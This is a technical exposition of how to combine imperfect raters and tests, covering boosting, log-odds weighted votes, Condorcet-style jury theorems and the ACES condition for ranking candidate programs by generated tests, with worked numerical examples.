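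AdaBoost often ranks well too, although it was not designed for ranking. Rudin and Schapire proved that if the pool includes a rater that always votes yes, AdaBoost and RankBoost eventually reach the same AUC on the labelled items. With a suitable threshold, RankBoost's scores also classify those items as well as AdaBoost does, so including the constant rater matters more than choosing between the two algorithms.

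### Log-odds weights for independent raters

Boosting requires no assumption about how the raters' errors are related. If the errors are independent, a simpler rule needs only each rater's accuracy p. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, showed that the best possible rule is then a vote that weights each rater by ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds that the rater is right. The rule assumes that yes and no are equally likely in advance.

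A vote from a rater with accuracy p multiplies the odds of the answer it favours over the other answer by p/(1 − p). If the raters are independent, these factors multiply, so their logarithms add. The answer with the larger total is more probable, and no rule can do better than always choosing the more probable answer.

Raters who are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time get weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The first outvotes the other two, so the best rule is to follow the first rater alone and be right 90% of the time. A majority vote of the three would be right only 79.2% of the time. Weaker raters can still help in a larger group. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, consider two people who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. Either of the first two alone is right 90% of the time and a simple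 majority of all five 87.7%, but the weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. The two better raters decide when they agree, and the majority of the other three decides when they don't.

A single accuracy is enough to weight a rater's votes only if the rater errs equally often on good and bad items. For other raters, a yes vote should add ln(α/β) to an item's score and a no vote should add ln((1 − α)/(1 − β)), which is negative for an informative rater. For the strict test with α = 0.40 and β = 0.05, a pass adds 2.08 and a fail subtracts 0.46. If a share π of the items is good, the score starts at ln(π/(1 − π)) instead of zero.

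Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, showed that the optimal rule's probability of error is at most exp(−Φ/2), where Φ is the sum of (p − ½) ln(p/(1 − p)) over the raters. This bound shrinks as raters join, and for 500 independent raters with an accuracy of 60%, it is about 1 in 25,000.

They also remarked that these weights closely resemble AdaBoost's. The AdaBoost weight is half the log-odds of 1 − ε, and halving every weight changes no verdict. But AdaBoost measures ε after reweighting the items, which matters when raters repeat each other. Suppose judge X is right on 80% of items and judge Y on 70%, with independent errors, and the pool contains Y three times because someone queried the same model under three names. Log-odds weights give X 1.39 and each copy of Y 0.85, so the copies total 2.54. Y therefore decides every case, and the accuracy is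 70%. AdaBoost gives X 0.69 and the first copy of Y 0.42, then stops because no rater has an edge on the reweighted items. X therefore decides every case, and the accuracy is 80%.

Sometimes the best rule is not a weighted vote. Shapley and Grofman describe three voters, each right 60% of the time overall. One is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which, and the other two are each independently right with probability 0.9. A unanimous vote must be wrong, because one of the three always is, so the best rule follows the majority when the vote splits and reverses it when the vote is unanimous. This rule is right 82% of the time, and simple majority is right 81% of the time. Neither log-odds weights nor boosting over these three voters can produce this rule, because in both methods a voter's yes always pushes the score in the same direction.

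In practice p is estimated from past answers, and a rater who has been right ten times out of ten would get an infinite log-odds weight. For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse the cautious weight p̂ − ½, where p̂ is the share of past answers that were right. This weight gives an outstanding rater less influence. Five raters with 60% accuracy who all agree would outvote one with 90% accuracy by 0.5 to 0.4, whereas with log-odds weights the single rater would win by 2.20 to 2.03.

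Modest errors in the estimated accuracies do limited damage. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* that if the estimates are right on average, the vote accuracy calculated from them is also right on average. The loss from not knowing the true accuracies is small and hardly depends on the number of raters, though it can be large in a single case. In one of their examples, the true accuracies are 60%, 60% and 90%, but the estimates are 80%, 60% and 80%. The weighted vote then becomes a simple majority vote, and its accuracy drops from 90% to 79.2%.

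Bai and colleagues also advise ignoring a rater whose accuracy is below one half instead of flipping its vote. A malicious rater that expects the flip could vote truthfully, so that its flipped vote counts toward the wrong answer. This matters little for a software test but could matter for a judge that someone else controls.

### When some of the known answers are wrong

Boosting keeps adding weight to items that the raters seem to get wrong, including mislabelled items that they get right. Suppose one item in 1,000 has the wrong recorded status, and ten raters in a row, each with a weighted error rate of 30%, vote for its real status. The algorithm counts each vote as an error and multiplies the item's weight by 1/(2 × 0.3), or about 1.67. The item starts with 0.1% of the total weight and has about 17% after ten rounds. From then on, the algorithm favours raters that agree with the wrong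 label. A log-odds weight is far less sensitive, because one wrong label in 1,000 changes a rater's measured accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

Schapire listed this sensitivity to noise among boosting's main weaknesses, but noted that it can also help find bad labels, because the items with the largest weights are often mislabelled or ambiguous. He illustrated this with handwritten digits. When boosting a pool of judges, it is therefore useful to check the recorded answers for the heaviest items and run the algorithm again. This check matters when the items are programs, because the "correct" answers usually come from a benchmark's own tests, and OpenAI's audits found many of those tests to be faulty. If nobody can recheck the answers, limiting the weight of any one item keeps a few bad labels from dominating the result. Shalev-Shwartz and Singer analysed a remedy of this kind.

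### How many labelled items it takes

The guarantee exp(−2γ²T) covers only the labelled items, and a large pool of coin-flipping raters can fit a few of those perfectly by luck. How well a vote does on new items depends partly on its margins. Høgsgaard and Larsen (2025), in *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers*, restate a bound by Leo Breiman for a weighted vote over m raters with a margin of at least g on all n labelled items. If new items come from the same source, the error rate on them is at most of the order of

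(ln m · ln n)/(g²n),

plus a smaller term that allows for an unlucky sample. The formula leaves out a constant, so it gives no exact sample size, but it shows what matters. Going from 20 raters to 400 only doubles the bound, while halving the margin quadruples it.

The number of rounds does not appear in the formula. Early theory suggested that a vote built over many rounds would fit the labelled items too closely, and Schapire notes that this does sometimes happen. But Schapire, Freund and colleagues observed in *Boosting the margin* (1997) that the error rate on new items usually does not rise even when the vote becomes very large, and sometimes keeps falling long after the vote has stopped making errors on the labelled items. They attribute this to the margins continuing to grow, as they do in the three-rater example between the third and sixth rounds.

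In the worst case, the best possible boosting method needs a number of labelled items proportional to d/(γ²η) to reach an error rate of η on new items. Here d is the VC dimension of the raters, which is the largest number of items on which they can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. A pool of m raters has a VC dimension of at most log₂ m, so at most 8 for 500 raters. Høgsgaard, Larsen and Ritzert proved in *AdaBoost is not an Optimal Weak to Strong Learner* that AdaBoost can need more items, by a factor of about ln(1/η). Their proof uses a learner designed to do harm. AdaBoost gives every labelled item some weight, so this learner can identify the items missing from the sample and return raters that are wrong about them. A program that picks the best judge from a fixed list does not do this, so the worst-case factor does not predict how many items AdaBoost will need with such a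 program.

Running the procedure on different samples and taking a vote removes the factor. Høgsgaard and Larsen showed that a majority vote of three AdaBoost runs, each on its own labelled sample, has the best possible expected error up to a constant. In *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) proved a similar result for any three classifiers that each fit their own third of the sample perfectly, which holds with high probability as well as on average. But with 150 labelled items, each run would train on only 50, and because these results ignore constants, they don't show whether splitting the sample would reduce error at that size.

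Bagging avoids the split by drawing many full-size samples, with replacement, from the same labelled items. In *Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners*, da Cunha, Larsen and Zou (2026) showed that a vote of AdaBoost runs on such samples comes close to the best possible for each particular set of raters, not only for the worst set with a given VC dimension. In place of d/γ² (their γ is twice the edge as defined here), they use the size of the largest set of items on which the raters would meet the weak-learner assumption whatever the true statuses were. This size measures how easily the raters could fit meaningless answers.

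For simple raters, the number of labelled items needed can be much smaller than d/γ². One example is a rater that compares a single numerical feature with a cut-off, which is how people usually turn a judge's score out of ten into a yes or a no. With k judges, where k is below 1/γ², the number of items grows roughly in proportion to √k/γ. Halving the edge γ then about doubles the number of items instead of quadrupling it.

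### Raters that persist and raters for single use

All of these methods need items with known answers on which the raters have already voted. Whether such items exist depends mostly on how long the same rater stays in use. A model judge with a fixed prompt can vote on thousands of old problems whose answers someone has checked, and then on a new problem. It keeps the same column in the vote matrix throughout, so a weight learned on the old rows applies to the new ones.

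A test written for one problem, by contrast, applies only to the candidate programs for that problem. It might check, for example, that a particular function returns 7 for a particular input. Its column covers only those programs, so computing its ε or δ requires knowing which of them are correct. Someone who knows that can pick a correct program without using the weights. Checking programs by hand until a correct one turns up doesn't help either, because the search is over as soon as there is a correct program on which to measure the tests.

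Boosting single-use tests makes sense only when the goal is to judge many programs for one problem, as in grading. A teacher with 200 submissions could mark 60 by hand, boost the tests on those, and use the resulting weighted vote to grade the other 140.

The tests may change from case to case while their source stays the same. Freund and colleagues combined raters of this kind to find the home pages of machine-learning researchers. The raters were 16 web search templates, one of which put the person's name next to the words "machine" and "learning". Each template produced a new query for each person, but the templates stayed the same, so Freund and colleagues could learn weights for them from 210 people whose correct home pages were known and apply those weights to other names.

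A model that writes tests resembles a search template. It writes new tests for every problem, but on solved problems we can measure how reliably correct programs pass a larger share of its tests than incorrect ones do. RankBoost can turn that share into a yes-or-no vote by choosing a cut-off together with the vote's weight. Freund and colleagues compared pages only with other pages found for the same person, and a similar restriction suits programs. If each pair consists of a correct and an incorrect program for the same problem, a test-writing model gets no credit merely because programs for easy problems pass more tests.

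The resulting weight applies to all of a model's tests, so if one model's tests have usually been better than another's, all of its tests on a new problem count for more, including the wrong ones. Using these weights also assumes that new problems resemble the old ones and that the raters have not changed. When a provider replaces the model behind a judge, the judge is in effect a new rater and has to vote on the labelled items again.

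## What it takes for the average rater to be informative

Boosting requires known answers, so it can't be used on a test written for one new problem, which comes with none. Jury theorems require less knowledge about each rater. If the raters' errors are independent, it can be enough that they beat chance on average. The required margin above chance depends on the size of the pool and on what the combined vote will be used for.

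### Condorcet's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the first jury theorem in 1785. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989) set out its assumptions in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*. A group of m voters chooses between two answers by simple majority, with m odd to avoid ties. Exactly one answer is right, and beforehand each is equally likely to be the right one. The voters choose independently, each with the same probability p of being right.

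As the group grows, the majority's probability of being right rises towards 1 if p is above one half and falls towards 0 if p is below one half. With p = 0.6, the majority is right 64.8% of the time for three voters, 75% for 11 and 98% for 101. With p = 0.51, the majority of 101 voters is right only 58% of the time, and it takes about 10,000 voters to reach 98%.

### Voters of unequal accuracy

Raters are rarely equally good, so the natural generalisation replaces p with the average accuracy p̄. Owen and colleagues proved that, as the group grows, the majority's probability of being right approaches 1 if p̄ stays at a fixed level above one half, however accuracy is spread among the raters, and approaches 0 if p̄ stays at a fixed level below one half. If p̄ is exactly one half, the limit can lie anywhere between 39% and 61%.

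In a small group, the majority can be wrong more often than right even when the average accuracy is above one half. Suppose three independent voters have accuracies of 1, 0.26 and 0.26, which average 0.507. The first voter is always right, so the majority is right whenever at least one of the other two is, which happens with probability 1 − 0.74² ≈ 45%. Owen and colleagues give an example of the reverse, in which accuracies of 0.72, 0.72 and 0 average only 0.48 but the majority is right 52% of the time.

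This happens because an average accuracy above one half only guarantees that the expected number of right votes is above m/2, while a majority needs (m + 1)/2, which is half a vote more. The voters with accuracies of 1, 0.26 and 0.26 cast 1.52 right votes on average, but a majority needs two.

When the average is close to one half, the worst case has the same shape in a group of any size: (m − 1)/2 voters are always right and the others are equally poor. The majority then fails only if all the poor voters are wrong together, so it is right with probability

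1 − [2m(1 − p̄)/(m + 1)]^((m + 1)/2).

This exceeds one half for three voters if p̄ is above 0.529, as Owen and colleagues found. The same formula gives thresholds of 0.524 for five voters, 0.514 for 11 and 0.502 for 101. To guarantee that the majority is right more than half the time, p̄ therefore has to exceed one half by roughly 0.19/m, which is tiny for a large pool.

Beating a coin is a low bar, since the average voter already does so. Philip Boland proved in 1989 that the majority is more accurate than the average voter whenever

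p̄ > ½ + 1/(2m).

Kanazawa (1998) restates this theorem in *A brief note on a further refinement of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*. The condition means that the expected number of right votes exceeds (m + 1)/2, the smallest possible majority. The average must therefore exceed 0.667 for three voters, 0.545 for 11 and 0.505 for 101. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the worst-case formula shows that any average above 5/9 (0.556) is enough for three voters.

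Boland's proof uses a theorem that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1956. Tang and Tang (2019) explain in *The Poisson binomial distribution* that, for a fixed average accuracy, the number of correct votes varies most when all voters are equally accurate. Unequal accuracies lower the variance by the sum of (pᵢ − p̄)². Lower variance makes a correct majority more likely if the expected number of correct votes exceeds the number needed for a majority, but can make it less likely if the expected number falls short. Three voters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 reach a correct majority 86.4% of the time, compared with 78.4% for three voters who each have the same average accuracy of 0.7.

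Kanazawa also extends Boland's result to supermajority rules, but the extension fails. It implies that under a two-thirds rule, 100 voters with an average accuracy of 0.673 are right more often than the average voter. If all 100 have that accuracy, they cast the required 68 right votes only about 49% of the time. When acceptance requires a supermajority, the average accuracy therefore has to be well above the required share of votes.

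### How quickly the excess may shrink

Adding raters often means adding worse ones, so their average accuracy may fall towards 50% as the pool grows. Paroush (1998) warned about this in *Stay away from fair coins*. Suppose the first voter is right 75% of the time, the second 62.5%, the third 56.25%, and so on, with the excess over 50% halving each time. Every voter beats chance, so the average of any number of them does too. But the majority of the first three is right only 71.5% of the time, less than the first voter alone, and the majority's accuracy falls to 50% as the group grows. This happens because the total excess never reaches half a vote, while the random variation in the vote count keeps growing.

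Berend and Paroush (1998) found the exact dividing line in *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?* In all practical cases, the majority's probability of being right approaches 1 if and only if

√m · (p̄ − ½) → ∞.

The excess may shrink, but more slowly than 1/√m. "Practical" means that some fixed share of the voters are neither almost always right nor almost always wrong. Without this proviso, the general condition is that the ratio of the expected surplus of right votes, Σpᵢ − m/2, to its standard deviation, √Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ), must grow without limit. The only other way to succeed is for more than half of the voters to be always right.

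Half of the proof is short enough to use directly. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, the majority fails with probability at most

1/[4m(p̄ − ½)²].

The number of correct votes exceeds m/2 by m(p̄ − ½) on average, with a standard deviation of at most √m/2, which is why the scale is 1/√m. *More, better or different?* (2024) gives the rule of thumb that p should be a bit larger than ½ + 1/√m. When p equals ½ + 1/√m, the expected surplus in a large group is two standard deviations, so the majority is right about 98% of the time. If p exceeds ½ by only half as much, the majority is right 84% of the time, however large the group.

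A large pool of m voters does better than chance with an average excess of about 0.19/m, but it needs an average excess of about 1/√m to guarantee that it is right about 98% of the time. For 500 voters, these values are 0.0004 and 0.045.

### From jurors to tests

When votes are independent only given an item's true status, a majority vote can do no better than chance even if every rater is more than 50% accurate, because accuracy averages over both possible answers. Suppose each of 500 tests passes 95% of the correct programs and 60% of the incorrect ones. On a balanced set, every test is 67.5% accurate. But a correct program passes about 475 tests and an incorrect one about 300, so a majority vote accepts both and is right on only about half of the programs.

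The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) therefore includes a conditional version, in which each voter must be right more than half the time whichever answer is true. Correspondingly, a large pool of unequal tests must have a mean α above one half and a mean β below one half, each by a fixed amount. The pool of 500 tests does not meet the requirement on β.

Ranking does not need it, because a program with 475 passes still ranks above one with 300. Sun and colleagues therefore state the condition for ACES, their method for ranking programs without known answers, in terms of δ. A test's δ is its average vote (+1, 0 or −1) on a random pair of one correct and one incorrect program. The sum S of the tests' votes is the difference between the two programs' pass counts. Its mean is mδ̄, where δ̄ is the mean δ over the pool.

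A second result by Hoeffding, from 1963, limits how often S can be zero or less. If independent quantities each stay within a range of width rⱼ, the probability that their sum falls short of its mean by t or more is at most exp(−2t²/Σrⱼ²). Here every vote lies between −1 and +1, so each width is 2 and Σrⱼ² = 4m. The incorrect program ties or wins only if S falls short of its mean by at least mδ̄, so

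P(S ≤ 0) ≤ exp(−2(mδ̄)²/(4m)) = exp(−mδ̄²/2).

The AUC of the ranking by pass counts is at least one minus this bound, so it is above one half if exp(−mδ̄²/2) is below one half, that is, if δ̄ > √(2 ln 2/m).

Sun and colleagues need somewhat more than this. ACES judges each test by how well its votes agree with the ranking that all the other tests produce, so that ranking must beat chance whichever test is left out. Leaving out a test with δ = 1 lowers the total δ from mδ̄ to mδ̄ − 1. Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold √2 times as high covers the loss, and their average condition is

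δ̄ > 2√(ln 2/m).

| Tests in the pool | Mean δ for the full pool to beat chance | Mean δ in the ACES condition | Total δ at the ACES threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 16.7 |
| 500 | 0.053 | 0.074 | 37.2 |
| 2,000 | 0.026 | 0.037 | 74.5 |

The condition is hard to meet with ten tests, because only a very good set of tests has a mean δ of 0.53, but it is easy to meet with 500.

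### The threshold is sufficient, not necessary

The mean δ must exceed zero by some margin. Suppose the three earlier voters, with accuracies of 1, 0.26 and 0.26, are now tests that are equally accurate on correct and incorrect programs. Their δ values are 1, −0.48 and −0.48, with a mean of 0.013. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect program, the incorrect program passes more tests 30% of the time, the correct one passes more 28% of the time, and they tie otherwise. The AUC is 0.489, slightly worse than chance.

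But the margin needed is much smaller than the ACES threshold. On a pair of programs, m tests give 2m votes, and a vote is right if it passes the correct program or fails the incorrect one. The correct program wins when more than m votes are right. If the two programs' results are also independent, this is a jury of 2m voters with an average accuracy of ½ + δ̄/2, and Hoeffding's 1956 theorem applies. The ranking therefore does at least as well as one from m equal tests with the same mean, and so beats chance, whenever the total δ is at least 1. A total of 2 is enough even if any one test is left out. For 500 tests, these totals correspond to means of 0.002 and 0.004, rather than 0.053 and 0.074.

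The ACES threshold is high because the 1963 inequality has to hold for every possible spread of votes. At the threshold, the inequality guarantees an AUC of 75% for the full pool. In a large pool of independent tests with the same mean, the actual AUC is about 99% or higher, because the variance of a test's vote on a pair is at most one half.

Whether the condition holds also depends on which tests are included. A test that every program passes has δ = 0, so it lowers the mean without affecting the ranking. Suppose 500 tests have a total δ of 30. Their mean is 0.06, below the threshold of 0.074. If every program passes 300 of them, removing those leaves 200 tests with a mean of 0.15, above the threshold of 0.118 for that number. Sun and colleagues remove such tests first. Duplicating tests does not help, because the copies are not independent, even though using four copies of each test would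 halve the calculated threshold and leave the mean unchanged.

### A pool in which four fifths of the tests are misleading

Suppose that 100 of 500 tests have δ = 0.9 and the other 400 have δ = −0.1. Most of the tests favour incorrect programs, but the mean δ is (90 − 40)/500 = 0.10, so the condition holds.

Suppose the good tests pass 95% of the correct programs and 5% of the incorrect ones, while the misleading tests pass 50% and 60%. On average, a correct program then passes 95 + 200 = 295 tests, and an incorrect one passes 5 + 240 = 245. The difference of 50 has a standard deviation of about 14, so the correct program passes more tests than the incorrect one in more than 99.9% of comparisons. The misleading tests add a lot of noise, but they cancel only nearly half of the correct program's lead on the good tests.

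Sun and colleagues note that their condition allows arbitrarily many misleading tests, but this is true only if those tests are weak enough or the good tests numerous enough. With the 100 good tests, the condition holds for up to 494 misleading tests with δ = −0.1. If the 400 misleading tests had δ = −0.25 instead, the total would be −10, and an incorrect program would usually outrank a correct one. A minority of strongly misleading tests, such as tests that require a wrong output that many incorrect programs produce, can therefore do more harm than a majority of mildly misleading ones.

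### Beating chance and picking a correct program

An AUC above one half describes how a rater ranks one random pair of programs, one correct and one incorrect. Someone who submits the top-ranked program needs a correct program to rank above every incorrect one, and with 100 incorrect programs there are 100 chances for one to rank first by luck.

Sun and colleagues bound Pass@k, the probability that at least one of the k top-ranked programs is correct. If none is, then at least k incorrect programs score as high as the best correct one or higher. Each incorrect program does so with probability at most exp(−mδ̄²/2), because the best correct program scores at least as high as any particular correct one. With n⁻ incorrect programs, the expected number that do so is therefore at most n⁻ exp(−mδ̄²/2). By Markov's inequality, the probability that a count reaches k is at most its mean divided by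 k, so

Pass@k ≥ 1 − (n⁻/k) · exp(−mδ̄²/2).

For 500 tests and 100 incorrect programs, this gives:

| Mean δ | AUC at least | Pass@1 at least | Pass@5 at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 91.8% | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 0.15 | 99.6% | 63.9% | 92.8% |
| 0.20 | 99.99% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

At a mean δ of 0.10, the bound on Pass@1 is 1 − 8.2, which is negative and so guarantees nothing. The bound becomes positive at a mean of 0.136 and reaches 99% at 0.192. A pool can therefore satisfy the ACES condition comfortably without any assurance that its top-ranked program is correct. Writing more tests also raises the bound, but at a mean of 0.10, a 99% guarantee would take about 1,840 tests. The number of incorrect programs matters less, because the required mean depends on it only through its logarithm. Increasing that number from 100 to 1,000 raises the mean at which the bound becomes positive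 from 0.136 to 0.166.

The ranking can still work when the bound gives no guarantee. In the pool with 400 misleading tests, an incorrect program matches or beats a given correct one about 0.03% of the time, so even with 100 incorrect programs the top-ranked program is correct at least 97% of the time. If the two programs' results on a test are independent, applying Hoeffding's inequality to the 2m separate votes, each with a range of 1, removes part of the bound's slack. This doubles the exponent to mδ̄², and the guarantee for Pass@1 at a mean δ of 0.10 rises from nothing to 33%.

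Unequal weights can improve the bound much more. For weights wⱼ, Sun and colleagues replace mδ̄² with

R = (Σwⱼδⱼ)²/Σwⱼ²,

which is largest when informative tests get weights proportional to their δ and all others get zero. R is then the sum of δⱼ² over the informative tests. In the pool with 400 misleading tests, that raises R from 5 to 81, and the bound on Pass@1 from nothing to practical certainty. Using these weights requires knowing or estimating each δ, whereas the average condition concerns only their mean.

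The assumption that all incorrect programs are alike is more worrying than the slack. The model behind the bound assumes that the probability of a program passing a test depends only on the test and on whether the program is correct. Suppose there is one correct program and 100 incorrect ones. The correct program passes 80% of the tests, 90 of the incorrect ones pass 20%, and the other ten are near misses that also pass 80%. The mean δ is 0.54, and the bound implies a Pass@1 of almost exactly 1. But if the tests cannot distinguish the near misses from the correct program, the top-ranked program is correct only one time in 11. The mean is high because of the 90 programs that pass few tests, which would not be chosen anyway. Selection depends on the mean δ calculated against the best incorrect programs.

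### Estimating the mean from a labelled sample

Estimating the mean δ is much easier than estimating every test's δ. The mean of α over the tests is the share of tests that a correct program passes on average, and the mean of β is the same share for an incorrect program. So

δ̄ = (average pass share of correct programs) − (average pass share of incorrect programs).

In the small matrix of five tests and six programs, the correct programs pass 4, 3 and 4 tests, an average pass rate of 0.733. The incorrect ones pass 3, 4 and 1, an average pass rate of 0.533. The difference, 0.2, is the mean of the five δ values.

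Suppose someone labels a random sample of programs and finds g correct and b incorrect. Each pass share lies between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality the estimate is too high by t or more with probability at most exp(−2t²/(1/g + 1/b)). With 20 programs of each kind, the 95% error margin is 0.39, which is too wide to be useful. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 1,200 of each.

The observed spread usually gives a much narrower margin. Suppose the 20 correct programs have an average pass share of 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the 20 incorrect ones have an average of 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The estimated mean δ is then 0.15, with a standard error of √(0.10²/20 + 0.15²/20) = 0.04. Subtracting 1.7 standard errors gives an approximate 95% lower limit of 0.08, which is just above the ACES threshold for 500 tests but still below the 0.136 at which the Pass@1 bound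 becomes nontrivial.

The standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.15 are much larger than they would be if the tests were independent given a program's status and all programs of the same status were alike. In that case, the pass shares in each group would have a standard deviation of at most 0.022. So some incorrect programs are much better than others, or the tests tend to pass and fail together. The lower limit of 0.08 is still a fair estimate of the mean, but the guarantees that assume independence no longer follow from it.

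The labelled programs must be a random sample. If someone checks only the programs with the most passes, the incorrect programs they label will have unusually many passes, and the estimate will be too low for the pool as a whole, though more relevant for picking the best program.

For tests written for a single problem, the labelled sample has to come from earlier problems, and it should be used to estimate the share of problems on which a model's tests meet the condition. Averaging δ over problems would hide the failures. A model with a mean δ of 0.4 on half of the problems and −0.1 on the rest averages 0.15 overall, but its average test is misleading on half of the problems. If the condition holds on 27 of 30 solved problems, a 95% confidence interval for the share runs from 73% to 98%. The interval is wide because there are only 30 problems, and labelling more programs for each problem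 would hardly narrow it.

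## Which of the two conditions is weaker

Sun and colleagues present the average condition behind ACES as a relaxation of the classical weak-learner condition behind boosting, for which they cite the RankBoost paper. They write that the classical condition requires every ranker to beat random, while theirs requires the rankers to beat random only on average, so a pool may contain any number of misleading tests.

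A condition on the mean δ is weaker than the same condition on every test, but boosting does not impose a condition on every test. If every test has a positive δ, the mean δ is positive too. The converse fails in the small matrix, where the mean δ is positive even though T4 is misleading.

### What RankBoost asks of its rankers

Freund and colleagues' main theorem about RankBoost gives a bound on misordered pairs that depends only on the ranker chosen in each round and on that round's pair weights. The theorem assumes nothing about the pool, so the guarantee needs only one useful ranker per round. That ranker can even be consistently wrong, because the algorithm can reverse it.

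Boosting tolerates misleading tests better than ACES does. Adding misleading tests to a pool never breaks the weak-learner assumption, but the average condition holds only while the good tests outweigh the misleading ones.

The two worked examples in the ACES paper meet the weak-learner assumption, which Sun and colleagues call the stricter condition, but fail the average-rater condition, which they call milder. Each example has eight programs and ten tests, and one of the tests passes all the correct programs and fails all the incorrect ones, so the weak-learner assumption holds with the largest possible edge. The mean δ is 0.16 in one example and 0.04 in the other, both below the formal ACES threshold of 0.53 for ten tests. Sun and colleagues describe the first example as a case where their assumption is well met, which is true only if the assumption is that the mean exceeds zero.

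A pool can miss the threshold even if every test in it beats chance. If every δ is 0.01, then 2√(ln 2/m) falls below the mean only when m exceeds 4 ln 2/0.01², or about 27,700 tests. The threshold is stricter than necessary in this case. On a random pair of one correct and one incorrect program, each test in effect votes for the correct program with probability δ, and is otherwise equally likely to favour either. If the tests are independent, their sum is symmetric noise plus some extra votes for the correct program, so the ranking beats chance with any number of tests, even after one is left out.

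The ACES condition descends from Condorcet's theorem, not from boosting. Condorcet's theorem assumes that every voter beats chance, but before ACES, Owen and colleagues had replaced that assumption with one about the average voter. The condition is easy to confuse with boosting because "weak learner" has a loose sense as well as a strict one. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, use the phrase loosely for classifiers whose average error is below one half, and they don't mention reweighting the items.

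### Which condition implies which

This section compares three conditions: every rater beats chance on the original items, for every weighting of the items some rater beats chance (the weak-learner assumption), and the average rater beats chance on the original items. Of the six possible implications between them, only one holds, which is that the first condition implies the third. Even that implication fails if the average rater must clear the ACES threshold instead of just beating chance.

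| If this holds | must this hold? | Answer | Reason or counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater beats chance | The average rater beats chance | Yes | The mean of positive numbers is positive |
| Every rater beats chance | The mean δ clears the ACES threshold | No | 500 tests, each with δ = 0.01; the threshold is 0.074 |
| Every rater beats chance | Weak-learner assumption | No | Ten raters, all right on the same 6 of 10 items |
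| Weak-learner assumption | Every rater beats chance | No | One perfect rater and nine that are always wrong |
| Weak-learner assumption | The average rater beats chance | No | One perfect rater and nine that are always wrong |
| The average rater beats chance | Every rater beats chance | No | The small matrix, where T4 is misleading |
| The average rater beats chance | Weak-learner assumption | No | Ten raters, all right on the same 6 of 10 items |

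In the pool with one perfect rater and nine that are always wrong, the perfect rater has an edge of ½ under any weighting of the items, so the weak-learner assumption holds with the largest possible edge. But average accuracy is only 10%, and the mean δ is −0.8. A majority vote is wrong about every item, while boosting selects the perfect rater in its first round.

In a milder and more realistic case, one test is perfect and 99 others pass or fail each program by coin flip. The mean δ is 0.01, which is positive but far below the ACES threshold of 0.17 for 100 tests. Counting passes ranks a correct program above an incorrect one only about 56% of the time, because the noise from the 99 coin flips is much larger than the perfect test's single vote.

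Suppose ten raters are all right on the same 6 of 10 items. Five items are good and five are bad, and the raters are right on three of each. Every rater then has an accuracy of 60% and a δ of 0.2, so the average rater beats chance. But if all the weight goes on the four items that the raters get wrong, no rater beats chance. No weighting of the raters, and no other rule based on their votes, gets more than 6 of the 10 items right, because every item gets either ten yeses or ten noes.

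With ten tests, a mean δ of 0.2 is above zero but below the ACES threshold. Seventy copies of one rater with a δ of 0.2 would exceed the threshold, but they would still be right on 6 of 10 items.

### Why neither implies the other

Both conditions concern the same table, which has a row for each item, a column for each rater, and an entry of +1 where the rater is right about the item and −1 where it is wrong. If half the items are good and half are bad, the average-rater condition requires the mean of all the entries to be positive. The weak-learner assumption requires that some set of weights on the raters gives every row a positive weighted mean.

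The average condition is stricter about raters, because it counts them all equally, and laxer about items, because success on some can make up for failure on others. The weak-learner assumption allows raters to have different weights, but the weighted vote must be right about every item. In the pool with the perfect rater, the mean entry is −0.8 and the best worst-case margin is 1. In the pool of ten identical raters, the mean entry is 0.2 and the best worst-case margin is −1.

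If a plain majority is right about every item, both conditions hold. If either condition holds, at least one rater must beat chance on the original items. Otherwise the mean could not be positive, as the average-rater condition requires, and the weak-learner assumption would fail when the items are weighted equally.

An older result on classifiers is strict on both counts, since it uses equal weights and sets a requirement on each item. *Popular Ensemble Methods* (2011) credits Hansen and Salamon with a proof that if the average error rate on a given item is below 50% and the errors are independent, the expected error on that item falls to zero as classifiers are added. It also warns that these assumptions rarely hold in practice. The pool of ten identical raters shows how much the per-item requirement matters, since its average error is 40% over all the items but 100% on four of them.

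The weak-learner assumption is brittle because it demands success on every item. *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (2026) describes a stream of items that includes a block with random labels. Spreading the weight evenly over that block leaves the learners with almost no edge, so the assumption fails for any fixed γ, even in a version that forbids concentrating the weight on a few items. It fails even though the learners are still informative about the rest of the stream. Such a block would have little effect on the average condition. If a fifth of the items have coin-flip answers, a rater with 70% accuracy on the others still has 66% overall.

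### What independence adds to the average condition

A weighted vote can be right about every item exactly when some version of the weak-learner assumption holds. *Of Dice and Games* (2024) extends this result to mistakes with unequal costs. Suppose that accepting a bad item costs 9 and rejecting a good one costs 1. Accepting at random 10% of the time has an expected cost of 0.9 on any item, good or bad, and no other random guess guarantees less. A learner with a guaranteed expected cost below 0.9 under every weighting can be boosted until it makes no mistakes. A guarantee of 0.9 or more is useless, because random guessing can meet it too.

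*Generalized Adaptive Boosting and the Geometry of Mistakes* (2026) covers promises that limit the two kinds of mistake separately, and again finds an exact line between those that allow boosting and those that random guessing can meet. The guesser in its proof estimates the share of good items under the current weights and guesses accordingly. For example, if it says yes at a rate equal to that share, without looking at any item, false acceptances and false rejections each make up at most 25% of the total weight.

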